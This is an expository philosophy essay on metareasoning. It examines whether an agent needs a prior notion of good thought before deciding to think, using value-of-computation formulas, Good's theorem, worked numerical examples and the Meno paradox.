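# Does a reasoning system need a prior notion of good thought before it can decide to think?

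## The question and the argument for answering yes

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do, including whether to think about a question at all, which line of thought to follow, and when to stop. Decision theorists, computer scientists and philosophers who work on it all face the same problem, which is that an agent has to choose a line of thought before it knows what that line will produce. If it already knew the result, it would have no need to think, so it must choose on some other basis. One argument concludes that an agent must therefore have some notion of what a good thought is before it decides to think. Whether that is right depends on what "notion" means and on a few premises that are less certain than they seem.

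### A bet on a calculation

Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 0.6, or a bet that pays the value of the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π, which is either 1 or 0. Should it work out the digit first? Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use this choice to expose a gap in Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. That theory assumes an agent that already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. All it can recommend here is to calculate the digit, then take the bet if the digit is 1 and the payment if it is 0. But the calculation is probably beyond any real machine. Oesterheld and colleagues think the sensible agent takes the 0.6, provided that it cannot predict such digits better than chance with the computing power it has. (Whether a cheap method of doing better exists is, as far as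 they know, an open question.)

When the digit is that far out, an agent has little to decide about thinking, because thinking will not produce the answer. The decision becomes a real one when the digit is closer. A laptop finds the thousandth digit in a moment, while a large cluster needs weeks for a digit far enough along. Somewhere in between, an agent could calculate the digit but might be better off taking the money and doing something else.

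The agent in this case has enough facts about the world but has not worked out everything that follows from them. It may know the definition of π perfectly, which fixes every digit, and still not know a particular digit. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. They contrast it with the situation of Alexei, an imaginary video-game player who can hold any game entirely in his head. Alexei may wonder which game he is playing, and may press buttons to find out, but he always knows how a given game would respond to given buttons. He therefore never has to decide whether to think. That decision arises only for agents too small to have worked everything out already, which includes all real agents.

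A computation here is an internal step or procedure that changes what a system estimates or believes without acting on the outside world. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) compares computing to ordinary inquiry, since looking at the world yields external information and computing yields internal information. Both use resources. Working out the digits of π belongs to the object level, where the agent reasons about what to do or believe. Asking whether to start on the digits belongs to the meta level, where the agent reasons about which reasoning to do. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) makes the same distinction and adds a ground level below both, where the agent carries out its action.

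Chess is a more familiar example. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* discusses a proposal by the statistician I. J. Good, who considered a program that expands positions in the tree of possible moves and passes their evaluations back up to the top. Those expansions are the object-level computations. A separate, meta-level process has to choose which position to expand next before the result of that expansion is known.

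### Four things a prior notion could be

A standard, in the broadest sense, is anything that ranks thoughts or computations as better or worse. At least four different things fit this definition, and people who disagree about the argument often have different ones in mind.

An explicit standard is one that the agent represents and can consult. jimrandomh (2009) gives an example in *How Much Thought*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Under this rule, the value of thinking about a decision is the loss from deciding wrongly multiplied by the net chance that thinking will correct a mistake, which is the chance of moving from a wrong answer to a right one minus the chance of moving from a right one to a wrong one. The value of further thought usually starts high and falls as the productive ideas run out, and one should stop when it drops below some threshold. A person facing the bet on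 π could write this rule down and apply it.

An implicit standard is a mechanism that favours some computations over others without representing why. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, build a very small example. An agent stands in a corridor of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. It has two internal "thought states". In one of them its starting habit is to walk left, away from the reward, and in the other its starting habit is to walk right. Switching between the two earns nothing and moves the agent nowhere. The agent then learns by repeatedly estimating how much reward its present habits lead to from each situation, and adopting whichever option scores best. After one round of this, an agent in the bad thought state switches to the good one before it sets off. It has come to favour a mental step, and it holds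 no description of what makes that step a good one. (The preference is temporary. After ten rounds the agent has learned to walk right from either thought state, and it no longer bothers to switch.)

An external standard is one that a designer, a training process or natural selection applies to a system from outside. Russell and Subramanian define one such standard, bounded optimality. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. They judge whole programs because designers control programs. One of their illustrations is an automated mail-sorting facility, where a program can score best by the designers' measure without containing that measure in its code. Demski and Garrabrant mention a superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. They object that an agent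 inside the world can't take that outside view when it thinks about how to think.

An answer test is a procedure that recognises an acceptable answer to a question without already having the answer. For example, someone looking for a divisor of a large number can check any candidate by dividing, even if the candidate was hard to find. The economist Herbert Simon's "satisficing" designs use a looser test. As Russell and Subramanian describe them, these designs deliberate until they reach a solution that meets a preset aspiration level. billswift, a commenter on jimrandomh's post, thought that logic in general is great for checking answers and not so good for generating them. The bet on π doesn't fit this definition well. The agent can tell that the answer has to be 0 or 1, but it has no obvious way to check a proposed answer of 1 without computing the answer itself.

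### The argument

With those meanings held open for the moment, the argument has five premises.

1. Deciding to think is choosing one computation over alternatives, and one of the alternatives is to act now.
2. Choosing a computation, as opposed to merely running it, needs a ranking of the alternatives.
3. The ranking must exist before the agent knows the output of the computation.
4. Ranking computations presupposes a standard for their outputs.
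5. That standard cannot always be the product of earlier chosen thinking, on pain of a regress.

So some standard precedes all chosen thinking.

The argument works if there is a first occasion on which the agent chooses to think. Whatever standard it uses then comes before all its chosen thinking, and by the fifth premise such a starting point must exist. The conclusion applies only to that first occasion. An agent could start with a crude standard, use it to work out a better one, and then drop the original. jimrandomh's rule is plainly a later standard of this kind, since jimrandomh had to think to formulate it.

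### Where each premise could fail

The first premise matches how researchers usually model deliberation. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), a deliberating agent can always stop and carry out the action that currently looks best, and it does so when no further computation is worthwhile. Hanna and Corrado's corridor agent likewise chooses one option at each step from a single set of movements and mental actions, so it can't walk while it thinks. The premise would be false of an agent that can do both at once, a design Hanna and Corrado mention as possibly better suited to real-time settings, where conditions can change while the agent thinks. Such an agent still selects among thoughts, but it doesn't have to give up acting to think.

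Many systems also think without deciding to. Hanna and Corrado point to game-playing programs, which usually search for as long as the application allows, and to an architecture that takes a fixed number of planning steps before each move. Some human thinking may be similar. Several commenters on jimrandomh's post reported that their answers come to them complete, and one, JulianMorrison, suspected that setting aside time for thought mostly produces noise. Introspection is weak evidence about mechanism. Still, if much useful thinking starts without a decision, the first premise holds, because it is only about deciding, but the argument applies to less of mental life than it seemed to.

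A coin toss is the obvious counterexample to the claim that choosing needs a ranking. An agent that flips a coin between calculating the digit and taking the 0.6 ends up doing one of them without ranking them. A defender can answer that this agent did not really choose, or that the coin expresses a tie and a tie is a kind of ranking. Either answer saves the premise by making it close to true by definition, so the premise can then support very little in the rest of the argument.

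The claim about timing is harder to assess because it could mean that a ranking must exist before a given output or, more ambitiously, before any output at all. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that faces a long series of decisions and considers many "hypotheses", procedures that each recommend an option and promise a certain reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to try its advice from time to time, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards on those trials fall further and further short of the promises. The agent therefore comes to trust procedures based on their record. On any given day, that record predates the day's output, so the modest reading stands. The ambitious reading looks doubtful, because there is no record on the first day and Oesterheld and colleagues require nothing in particular of the agent then. For example,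 if remote digits of π are effectively random, the agent has to learn in the long run to treat them as even bets, but it need not start out doing so. If a system can begin selecting without a ranking and form one from the results, the third premise is false in the form the argument needs.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, that ranking computations requires a standard for their outputs. This premise would be false if computations could be ranked by something other than the quality of the thoughts they produce, such as habit, how little computing they take, or the rewards that have tended to follow them. The corridor agent seems to work like this. Hanna and Corrado prove that their agent switches from acting to thinking in a given situation only if its current habits lead to more reward from the new thought state than from the old one. Nothing grades the thought state as a thought.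 Russell and Subramanian take a similar view of agents in general. They hold that what an agent does matters first, and that whether it thinks at all is a further question.

A defender will say that reward is the standard for outputs, since a thought is good to the extent that it leads to reward. That is a fair reply, but the argument would then show only that an agent needs some prior measure of how well things are going. Many people who doubt that an agent needs a prior notion of good *thought* would readily accept that.

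The last premise fails if an endless chain of standards is acceptable, or a circle in which each standard supports the next. Few people find the endless chain attractive in practice, since *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* notes that choosing computations optimally at one level takes a lot of computation at the level above. The commenter gjm, replying to jimrandomh, granted that budgeting thought leads in principle to an infinite regress, but added that people cut it off early and do what feels best. If so, that feeling is a candidate for the unchosen standard that the argument is meant to establish.

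### How much the conclusion claims

If a notion of good thought means an explicit standard, the argument concludes that nothing can decide to think until it represents a rule for judging thoughts. This is a bold claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the corridor agent, which comes to select mental steps without such a rule.

If the notion of good thought can be an implicit standard, the claim that a system needs one is much weaker, though not empty. Hanna and Corrado stress that the agent's starting habits determine whether thinking emerges. If both thought states had started with the same habit, the agent would have gained nothing by switching between them and would not have learned to switch. The starting habits therefore have to differ. It is unclear whether that difference counts as a "notion", and this answer may disappoint someone who wanted to know what an agent must understand before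 it can think.

If the standard is external, the conclusion is only that a designer or a training process favoured some ways of computing over others, which can be true even if the agent has no view about good thought. If the standard is a test for answers, whether the agent needs one before deciding to think seems to depend on the question. It is plausible that someone looking for a divisor needs one, but implausible that someone deciding whether to compute a digit of π does, since that person has no independent way to check the digit and may still have an excellent reason to compute it.

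The argument is hard to defend because its premises are not all most plausible in the same sense. The second premise, that choosing needs a ranking, is easy to accept if any built-in tilt counts as a ranking. The fourth, that ranking computations presupposes a standard for their outputs, sounds right mainly when one pictures an agent judging a thought, which is the explicit sense or something near an answer test. If someone accepts the second premise in the first of these senses and the fourth in the other, the argument gives them no reason to accept the conclusion in either.

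## How the worth of a computation is calculated

One premise of the argument is that choosing a computation requires ranking the alternatives, and another is that any such ranking presupposes a standard for what the computations produce. Decision theorists and computer scientists already have a method for ranking computations, whose inputs we can examine. They score each computation by its value of computation, which is how much running it is expected to improve the agent's eventual decision, minus what the agent loses by running it.

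### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is worth 20 if a long calculation comes out positive, and nothing otherwise. The agent has every number it needs for the calculation but has not done it yet, and it puts the probability of a positive result at 0.4. On average B is worth 8, so an agent that had to choose immediately would take A.

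If the agent runs the whole calculation first, the result is positive with probability 0.4, and the agent switches to B and gets 20. With probability 0.6 the result is negative, and the agent keeps A and gets 10. That averages 14, which is 4 more than the agent could expect without the calculation. The calculation is therefore worth 4 before subtracting any loss from running it, and the agent should run it if that loss is less than 4.

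A quicker method that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth less. It returns "positive" with probability 0.44, of which 0.32 is correct results and 0.12 is false alarms. After a "positive" result, the probability that the true answer is positive is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. B is then worth about 14.5, so the agent takes it. After a "negative" result, B is worth only about 2.9, so the agent keeps A. The average payoff across both results is 12, so this method is worth 2 before any deduction for the computation itself.

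Both calculations follow one formula. Write $c$ for the computation, $o$ for a possible result, and $EU(a \mid o)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ once the agent has seen that result. Then

$$\text{VOC}_1(c)=\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a EU(a\mid o)\;-\;\max_a EU(a)\;-\;\text{cost}(c).$$

The first term is the value the agent can expect if it performs $c$ and then takes whichever action looks best. The second is what it can expect if it acts now. The subscript marks this as the one-step value, calculated as if the agent acts right after $c$.

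A result adds value only if it would change the agent's choice. A method that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here, because a "positive" report raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.5, which makes B worth 10, the same as A. The 80% method is also worth nothing if A is worth 15 instead of 10, because B is still worth less than 15 after a positive report.

### From buying information to buying thought

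The formula began as a way to value facts about the outside world. In the early 1960s, statisticians and control theorists wanted to know when an experiment would be worth its cost and delay. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) lists Ronald Howard's 1966 work among the classic sources. Howard asked how much a decision maker should pay for a piece of information. The first calculation above follows his approach, in which perfect information is worth at most the amount by which it would improve the decision on average.

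Icard credits I. J. Good, whose proposal for chess programs came up earlier, with seeing that the analysis of information applies unchanged when the step that yields the information is purely internal. According to Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Good distinguished two kinds of rationality in 1952. Type I rationality is consistency with the axioms of decision theory regardless of the cost of reasoning, while Type II rationality takes that cost into account.

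Horvitz and colleagues calculated the worth of computation in a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program has to advise whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she doesn't need it, she faces a long stay in hospital and a risk of pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and doesn't get it, she may go into cardiac arrest. The right advice depends on whether the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. The program computes that probability from a network of medical facts, and it can stop early with upper and lower bounds on it. In a typical run, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. Delay also does harm, because treatment becomes less useful the longer a patient has been in failure.

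Suppose the threshold for recommending the ventilator is 0.3 and the bounds on the estimate are 0.4 and 0.8. The rest of the computation could still change the estimate a lot, but it could not change the advice, so the program should stop and recommend the ventilator. If the bounds were 0.2 and 0.8, the advice could still change, so it may be worth continuing. In the sample cases that Horvitz and colleagues tried, the estimate could cross the threshold well before the program finished.

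Russell and Wefald applied the idea to games in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, presented at the same conference in 1989. Their program, MGSS*, repeatedly picks the search step with the highest estimated value, treating each step as if it were the last. It soundly beat a standard search method at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to evaluate.

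### How a fixed result can be uncertain

The probability of 0.4 in the worked case expresses logical uncertainty. Standard decision theory does not allow this, because it requires a probability of 0 or 1 for any result that follows from what the agent knows. Leonard Savage, who did much to build that theory, raised the problem in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π, like the one that Oesterheld and colleagues use. He suspected that accounting for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

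Good responded by letting probabilities change through thinking alone, and he called these dynamic probabilities. Horvitz and colleagues make the idea usable by defining a quantity φ, the number the program would report if it had time to finish. φ is fixed but has not yet been computed, so the program assigns a probability distribution to its possible values. If the program has to act at once, it uses the mean of that distribution.

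An agent can assign a probability to the result of a calculation even though that result is fixed, just as it can for an exam result in a sealed envelope. It can have ordinary evidence about a calculation it has not done, for instance that four in ten similar calculations came out positive. But logic alone could in principle settle the calculation, unlike the exam result. To keep its probability at 0.4, the agent has to treat "the calculation comes out positive" as a bare event and ignore the arithmetic that connects this event to what it already knows.

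Icard separates the problem of describing a mind that hasn't drawn all the consequences of its beliefs from the problem of deciding which deliberations are worth the resources they use. He argues that one can solve the second without solving the first. He seems right about the formula, since it uses only the probabilities of the results and doesn't depend on why the agent is unsure. But then whatever decision theorists prove from the axioms holds only within the agent's simplified model of its own calculation.

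### Free information

One such result is Good's theorem of 1967. It states that an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931 and to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930. (The note later appeared in print as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).)

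The proof is short. An agent that ignores the evidence has to pick one action to cover every possible result. An agent that looks can still pick that same action after each result, and it can also pick a different one wherever that would be better. So it does at least as well on average:

$$\sum_o P(o)\max_a EU(a\mid o)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_o P(o)\,EU(a\mid o)=\max_a EU(a).$$

For the 80% method, the left side is 12 and the right side is 10. For the 60% method, both sides are 10, because no result would give the agent a better option than the one it already has.

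The equality on the right holds only if the agent's present estimate of each action equals the average of the estimates it expects to have after thinking. Option B in the worked case meets this condition, since 0.44 × 14.5 plus 0.56 × 2.9 comes to 8, the original estimate. Icard calls this a reflection principle. An agent that satisfies it may be sure that thinking will change its estimate, but it can't expect the estimate to rise on average, because it would then have a reason to raise the estimate now.

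Good also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities, revises them by conditionalization (on learning a result, it adopts the probabilities it had already assigned on the supposition of that result), and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. He assumes too that looking doesn't affect how well any action turns out. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to agents who learn from evidence they aren't certain of. *Can free evidence be bad?* proves that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such agents decide. A post titled *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false and questions the presuppositions of the proof. Icard mentions games in which a player can be at a disadvantage because it is common knowledge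 that the player has looked. Thinking can do harm in other ways too, but the important assumption for the premises about ranking is that the evidence is free.

If thinking used no resources and Good's other assumptions held, an agent would not need to rank computations, because it could run all of them in any order without expecting to end up worse off. It needs a ranking only because its resources are too limited to run them all. The premise that choosing a computation needs a ranking therefore holds at best for agents with limited resources, and the need for a ranking has little to do with the nature of thought.

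### Looking more than one step ahead

The 60% method was worth nothing on its own. Now suppose the agent has two such methods, whose errors are unrelated. They have to be different methods, because running one deterministic routine twice would produce the same result twice. If both return "positive", which happens with probability 0.24, the probability of a positive answer rises to 0.6 and B becomes worth 12, which is 2 more than A. In every other case the agent does no better than to keep A, so the pair is worth 0.24 × 2, or 0.48.

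An agent that applies the one-step formula will not discover this. If running a method subtracts 0.1 from utility, the formula gives the first one a value of −0.1, so the agent stops and takes A. A better plan is to run one method and run the other only if the first returns "positive". A and B are then tied, and the remaining method is worth 1. This happens 48% of the time, so the agent runs 1.48 methods on average. The plan gains 0.48 on average, or about 0.33 after subtracting 0.148 for running the methods.

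*Selecting Computations* (2012) describes a model in which an agent chooses between two options. The agent knows the first option's chance of success, but the second's could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. It can simulate the second option before choosing. If the first option's chance is 0.7, one simulated success raises the estimate for the second from 0.5 to only 0.67, so the agent would still choose the first. Two successes in a row raise it to 0.75, so the agent would switch to the second.

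Russell and Wefald knew about the problem and showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general, although their program did well with it. According to *Learning to select computations*, the one-step rule is the best possible when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before. The 60% methods do not meet this condition. One is worth 0, two are worth 0.48, a third adds nothing, and four together are worth about 0.83. When the condition fails, the rule stops too early. The same paper gives the example of an emergency manager who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit would do great harm, so one reassuring simulation may not be enough to cancel an evacuation where two or more would be.

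The full theory therefore counts later computations as well. It treats deliberation as a metalevel Markov decision process, a type of sequential decision problem in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the present action. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines it by four components:

- a set of beliefs, which are the states of the process
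- a set of computations, which are its actions, together with a special action that ends deliberation
- for each belief and computation, the probabilities of the beliefs that could come next
- a reward for each action, which is minus the cost for a computation and the utility of the resulting course of action for stopping

If $T(b,c,b')$ is the probability that computation $c$ turns belief $b$ into belief $b'$, the most that an agent with belief $b$ can expect is

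$$V(b)=\max\Big\{\max_a EU_b(a),\;\max_c\Big[-\text{cost}(c)+\sum_{b'}T(b,c,b')\,V(b')\Big]\Big\}.$$

The value of a computation is the quantity in square brackets minus what the agent would get by acting at once. The only change from the one-step formula is that $V(b')$, which allows for more thinking, replaces the value of acting immediately on the new belief. The equation is solved by working backwards. With two 60% methods at 0.1 each, an agent that has had one "positive" report and has one method left can expect 10.9. At the outset it can expect 0.48 × 10.9 plus 0.52 × 10, minus the 0.1 for the first method, or about 10.33. This is more than the 10 it would get from A right away, so it should start thinking.

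Some computations earn their value entirely by directing later ones. Icard develops an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which a data scientist must report whether the roads will be icy. The scientist can attempt an exact calculation, which may prove infeasible, or run an approximate simulation. There is also a cheap preliminary step, which is to find out whether the exact calculation is feasible. That step reveals nothing about ice and can't change the report by itself, so the one-step formula gives it a negative value. Yet the best plan begins with it. On Icard's payoffs and probabilities, reporting at once is worth −2.5, attempting the exact calculation straight away is worth −0.4, simulating is worth 1.25, and taking the preliminary step first is worth 2.35. (Icard prints lower totals for the last two, apparently because of an arithmetical slip in the value of the simulation,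 but the same plan comes out on top.)

Solving the whole process is usually far too much work, which raises the question of how much work the meta level itself takes. An agent can often calculate lower and upper limits on the benefit of starting to compute. *Learning to select computations* places the true benefit between the one-step value and the value of perfect information, as long as more computation never makes the expected decision worse. Its learned approximation starts from those limits. For the 60% methods in the worked case, the limits are 0 and 4, which do little to determine whether computing is worthwhile.

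*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* instead values actions under two extreme assumptions, either that the agent will do no more computing or that it will do an unlimited amount. Its author, Sezener, gives the example of a chess player who avoids a complicated move because there won't be time to think through what follows. The move's value depends on how much thinking will come after it. The reflection principle needs care in such cases. If more thought will let the player plan later moves better, the value of a line of play rises on average as the player thinks, and an estimate that leaves this out is too low from the start.

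### What the agent has to have beforehand

In all these calculations, the agent judges a thought only by its effect on the choice of action. Icard defends this view for inference in general, which he takes to be a means to whatever end the agent is pursuing. In one of his examples, a waiter carries three dishes to a table of three. Once the waiter has learned who ordered two of them, any number of conclusions follow by valid logic, and the useful one is that the third dish belongs to the third person. Icard also cites Alan Turing, who observed in 1950 that a reasoner who obeys the rules of logic still has a very large number of permitted steps at each stage. According to Turing, the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, but doesn't make the reasoning fallacious. Soundness is therefore a good standard for the outputs of thinking, but it doesn't rank the permitted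 steps.

This setting counts against the fourth premise, that ranking computations presupposes a standard for their outputs. Suppose a method gives the wrong answer 80% of the time. If the agent knows this, the method is worth 2, the same as one that is right 80% of the time, because the agent can take each answer to mean its opposite. If the outputs were graded as thoughts, the two methods would presumably get very different grades.

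A belief counts as good here only if it helps the agent pick the better-paying option. When A's payment rises to 15, the 80% method leads to the same beliefs as before but is worth nothing. This counts against a possible defense of the premise, which is that the agent grades the belief it ends up with and both methods lead to equally good beliefs.

So the agent can take its standard from the utility of actions, but that utility doesn't fully determine how it ranks computations. Suppose two agents value payments identically and face the same options, but one believes a method is right 80% of the time and the other believes 60%. The first will pay up to 2 for the method and the second will pay nothing, because they forecast differently how the computation will change their estimates. If the true figure is 60%, the first agent will do no better on average by following the method's reports than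 by taking A, and if it paid 1 for the method, it will end up with 9 on average.

According to Icard, when an observer describes an agent's deliberation from outside, the agent needs only some estimates that change as it thinks. An agent that applies the theory to itself also needs beliefs about how its beliefs are likely to change, and ideally those beliefs satisfy the reflection principle. The formula of Horvitz and colleagues has the same requirement, because it averages over the probability distributions that the program might hold after thinking for longer. Such forecasts are often easy in everyday cases. A driver choosing between two highways may have no idea what estimate of the traffic a minute's thought will produce, but still know that thinking about traffic is a better use of that minute than thinking about roadworks.

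In I. J. Good's framework, a forecast of this kind is more naturally read as an ordinary belief than as a prior notion of good thought, even though an agent that rates one method at 80% and another at 60% seems to be judging how good they are. The 80% is a belief about how often the method's report matches the true result, and the agent could hold the same kind of belief about a barometer and the weather. The belief becomes a reason to prefer one method only when combined with payoffs. The agent therefore needs a utility for outcomes and some beliefs about its own workings in advance, neither of which is by itself a standard for thoughts.

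These beliefs can also be rough. A common approach is to sort computations by easily detected features and learn from experience what each type tends to be worth. Icard notes that such estimates routinely violate the reflection principle and sometimes do not even form proper probabilities, but still tend to improve performance.

An agent can choose its computations well without ranking them. In one of Icard's simulations, agents faced random decision problems and could draw samples from an internal model before choosing, with a penalty for each sample. Seven agents each drew a fixed number. The eighth consulted a simple rule that looked only at the size of the penalty and returned 1, 2, 4, 9 or 15 samples, with more samples when the penalty was smaller. Over 100,000 runs it averaged 68.5, against 67.4 for the best of the fixed agents, even after a deduction equal to the penalty for one sample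 for consulting the rule. It never compared drawing two samples with drawing four. A theorist can rank those options from outside and explain why the rule works, but the agent doesn't make that ranking. This counts against the second premise if the agent itself must make the ranking. If a rule that settles on one number of samples already counts as a ranking, the premise survives but requires only an implicit standard.

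### Thinking that serves no decision

Plenty of thinking seems unrelated to any decision. Someone may work through a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers because they want to know why it's true, without planning to use the result. By the formulas above, this effort is wasted. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, prove a strong version of this for tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of reward. Under the best policy, the agent computes before acting only if it ends up acting differently than it would have without computing.

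That is stricter than anything in the worked case, where the agent was right to run the 80% method even though a "negative" report would not change its choice. The difference seems to arise because each computation in Godara and Alemán's main example adds a known piece to the agent's plan, so an agent with an ideal policy can foresee where it will lead. They explain the waste by pointing out that most future situations never arise, so the agent does better to wait and think about the ones that do. This explanation assumes that the penalty for thinking is no higher later than it is now. In their model, a computation carries a constant penalty and takes no time away from acting.

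Real agents often have spare time now but will have none later. Horvitz and colleagues propose that a program use its idle time, when no patient is waiting, to study how its own methods perform. That work affects no current decision about a patient, but it may save one later. Much of what people call understanding could be valuable in the same way, as preparation for decisions they can't yet describe. This value is hard to calculate because the agent would need probabilities for problems it hasn't thought of, but the difficulty is practical, and the value still comes from actions.

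The reply is less convincing for the person with the proof about primes, who may be quite sure the proof will never be useful. In this case, one can include the value of understanding directly in the utility function. Icard mentions a reading of the philosopher John Dewey on which some mental states can be ends in themselves. Suppose the agent in the worked case values knowing the result of the long calculation at 5, whatever it does afterwards, and A is now worth 30. The result can't affect the choice, because B is never worth more than 20. The calculation is still worth 5 before any deduction for carrying it out, and the formulas need no other change.

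This saves the theory, but it also partly supports the fourth premise. The 5 does not come from the payoff of A or B, so the agent has to value states of understanding in their own right. It presumably also has to value the proof about primes above an equally accurate count of the tiles on a bathroom floor. That is a standard for the outputs of thinking in the sense the premise requires. An agent that is curious for curiosity's sake apparently needs such a standard, though one that thinks only in order to act does not. The curious agent's standard might be no more than an unstated preference for some questions over others.

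## Choosing to think when the answer cannot be foreseen

The value-of-computation formula averages over the results a computation might return, so an agent can apply the formula only if it can say what those results are. This is easy when computing a binary digit of π, which must be 0 or 1, but much harder when wondering what a number is or looking for a kind of solution nobody has thought of. The argument's third premise is that an agent must rank its computations before it knows their outputs. It is unclear how an agent could do this when it can't list the possible outputs.

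### Meno's question

Plato raised a version of this problem in the *Meno* (80d–e). Socrates admits he doesn't know what virtue is and suggests that he and Meno look for it together. Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing at all what it is, and how they would recognise it if they happened to find it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma: nobody can inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

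Plato's own answer is that the soul learned everything before birth, so inquiry is recollection. To illustrate this, Socrates asks an enslaved boy for the side of a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy first doubles the side, which gives sixteen square feet when he needs eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. With a lot of prompting, he arrives at the diagonal of the original square. A simpler lesson than Plato's is that the boy could reject his first two answers before he knew the right one, because he could work out the area of a square in front of him.

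Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, discusses the philosopher Michael Polanyi's modern version of the dilemma, in which someone who knows what they are looking for has no problem to solve, and someone who doesn't know can't expect to find anything. Polanyi concluded that scientists must rely on tacit knowledge, which they have but can't make explicit. Bradie thought one could escape the dilemma without it. Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed and located the error in the premise that there is no problem if you know what you are looking for. He thought Bradie's example refuted this premise but didn't explain why it is false in general, so he set out to describe the conditions under which it fails.

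One such condition is having a test for the answer. A person with such a test knows what they are looking for, in the sense that they would recognise it, but may still have a lot of work to do to find it.

### Recognising an answer

Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Few people can name the pair, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying. For example, 81 × 99 fails because it equals 8,019, while 83 × 97 equals 8,051.

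In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, McCarthy calls a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms any correct solution in a finite number of steps. The test may run forever on an incorrect one. For example, someone looking for an input that makes a certain program stop can test a candidate by running the program on it. The candidate is correct if the program stops, but if the program is still running after a year, the candidate may be wrong or may just need longer. The searcher can avoid getting stuck on one candidate by testing many in rotation, a few steps at a time.

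A machine that can generate candidate solutions and test them can in principle solve any problem whose solutions people can recognise. Marvin Minsky points out in *The Puzzle Principle*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, that this is rarely practical. If there are a thousand ways to attach two boards, there may be a billion ways to nail four together, and a machine that tried combinations blindly would take inconceivably long to build a bridge. It needs some notion of progress towards the goal. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) similarly describe intelligence in a system with limited resources as trying the likely solutions early.

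The answer test does not supply that order. One way to factor 8,051 is to divide it by each prime number in turn, which succeeds on the twenty-third try. Another is to look for a square number that exceeds 8,051 by a smaller square. This works on the first try, because 90² is 8,100, which exceeds 8,051 by 49, or 7². The factors are therefore 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. For 8,049, which is 3 × 2,683, dividing by primes works on the second try, while the method of squares takes 1,254 tries. Multiplying the factors checks the answer whichever method found it, so to choose between the methods, an agent needs a belief about how far apart the factors are likely to be.

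### A question with no agreed test

Nobody can check a proposed answer to the question "what is a number?" by multiplication. The logician Gottlob Frege identified numbers with certain collections, which he called extensions, and assumed that every concept has an extension. According to Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Frege understood his system perfectly well but did not realise that it entailed a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it in 1902.

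Freedom from contradiction is a test of sorts, since a contradiction can rule out a wrong answer. But unlike McCarthy's test, which always confirms a right answer and may never reject a wrong one, it never confirms a right answer. For example, later mathematicians defined the numbers as sets in at least two incompatible ways that give the same arithmetic and have no known contradictions. The number 2 is a member of the number 4 under one definition but not the other, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer either.

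In philosophy, it is often very hard to think of a good definition, somewhat easier to think of a counterexample to a bad one, and usually trivial to see that a counterexample is genuine once someone has produced it. So a person starting on a philosophical question can reasonably expect an afternoon's thought to rule out at least one bad definition. Meno's worry about recognition still applies, since this person might hit on the correct definition and not know it. But they can decide to start thinking even if they might not know when to stop.

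### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In an old Chinese story, the warlord Cao Cao wants to know how much an elephant weighs. His advisers can think only of building an enormous balance or butchering the animal and weighing the pieces. His young son Cao Chong suggests leading the elephant onto a boat, marking the waterline, and then replacing the elephant with stones until the boat sinks to the same mark. The stones are small enough to weigh. The advisers presumably knew that a heavier load makes a boat sit lower, so they had the facts they needed but had not put them together.

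The advisers had not thought of the boat method, which is different from thinking it unlikely. A probability distribution covers only the possibilities an agent has distinguished, and theirs did not include the boat. They could have added "some other method" with a probability of 0.1. But the formula also requires the value of the best action if that possibility is true, and they could not work out the value of a method they had not described. Once Cao Chong proposed the boat, they would have had to divide the 0.1 between it and whatever else they still hadn't thought of, and the original distribution does not determine how.

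They could have used experience. If one hour of brainstorming in ten had produced a method that saved 50 coins, they could estimate that another hour would be worth about 5 coins, without having to describe the method it might produce. The estimate is crude, and it will be wrong if elephants are unlike the problems they brainstormed about before, but it is enough to compare an hour of thought with an hour of carpentry.

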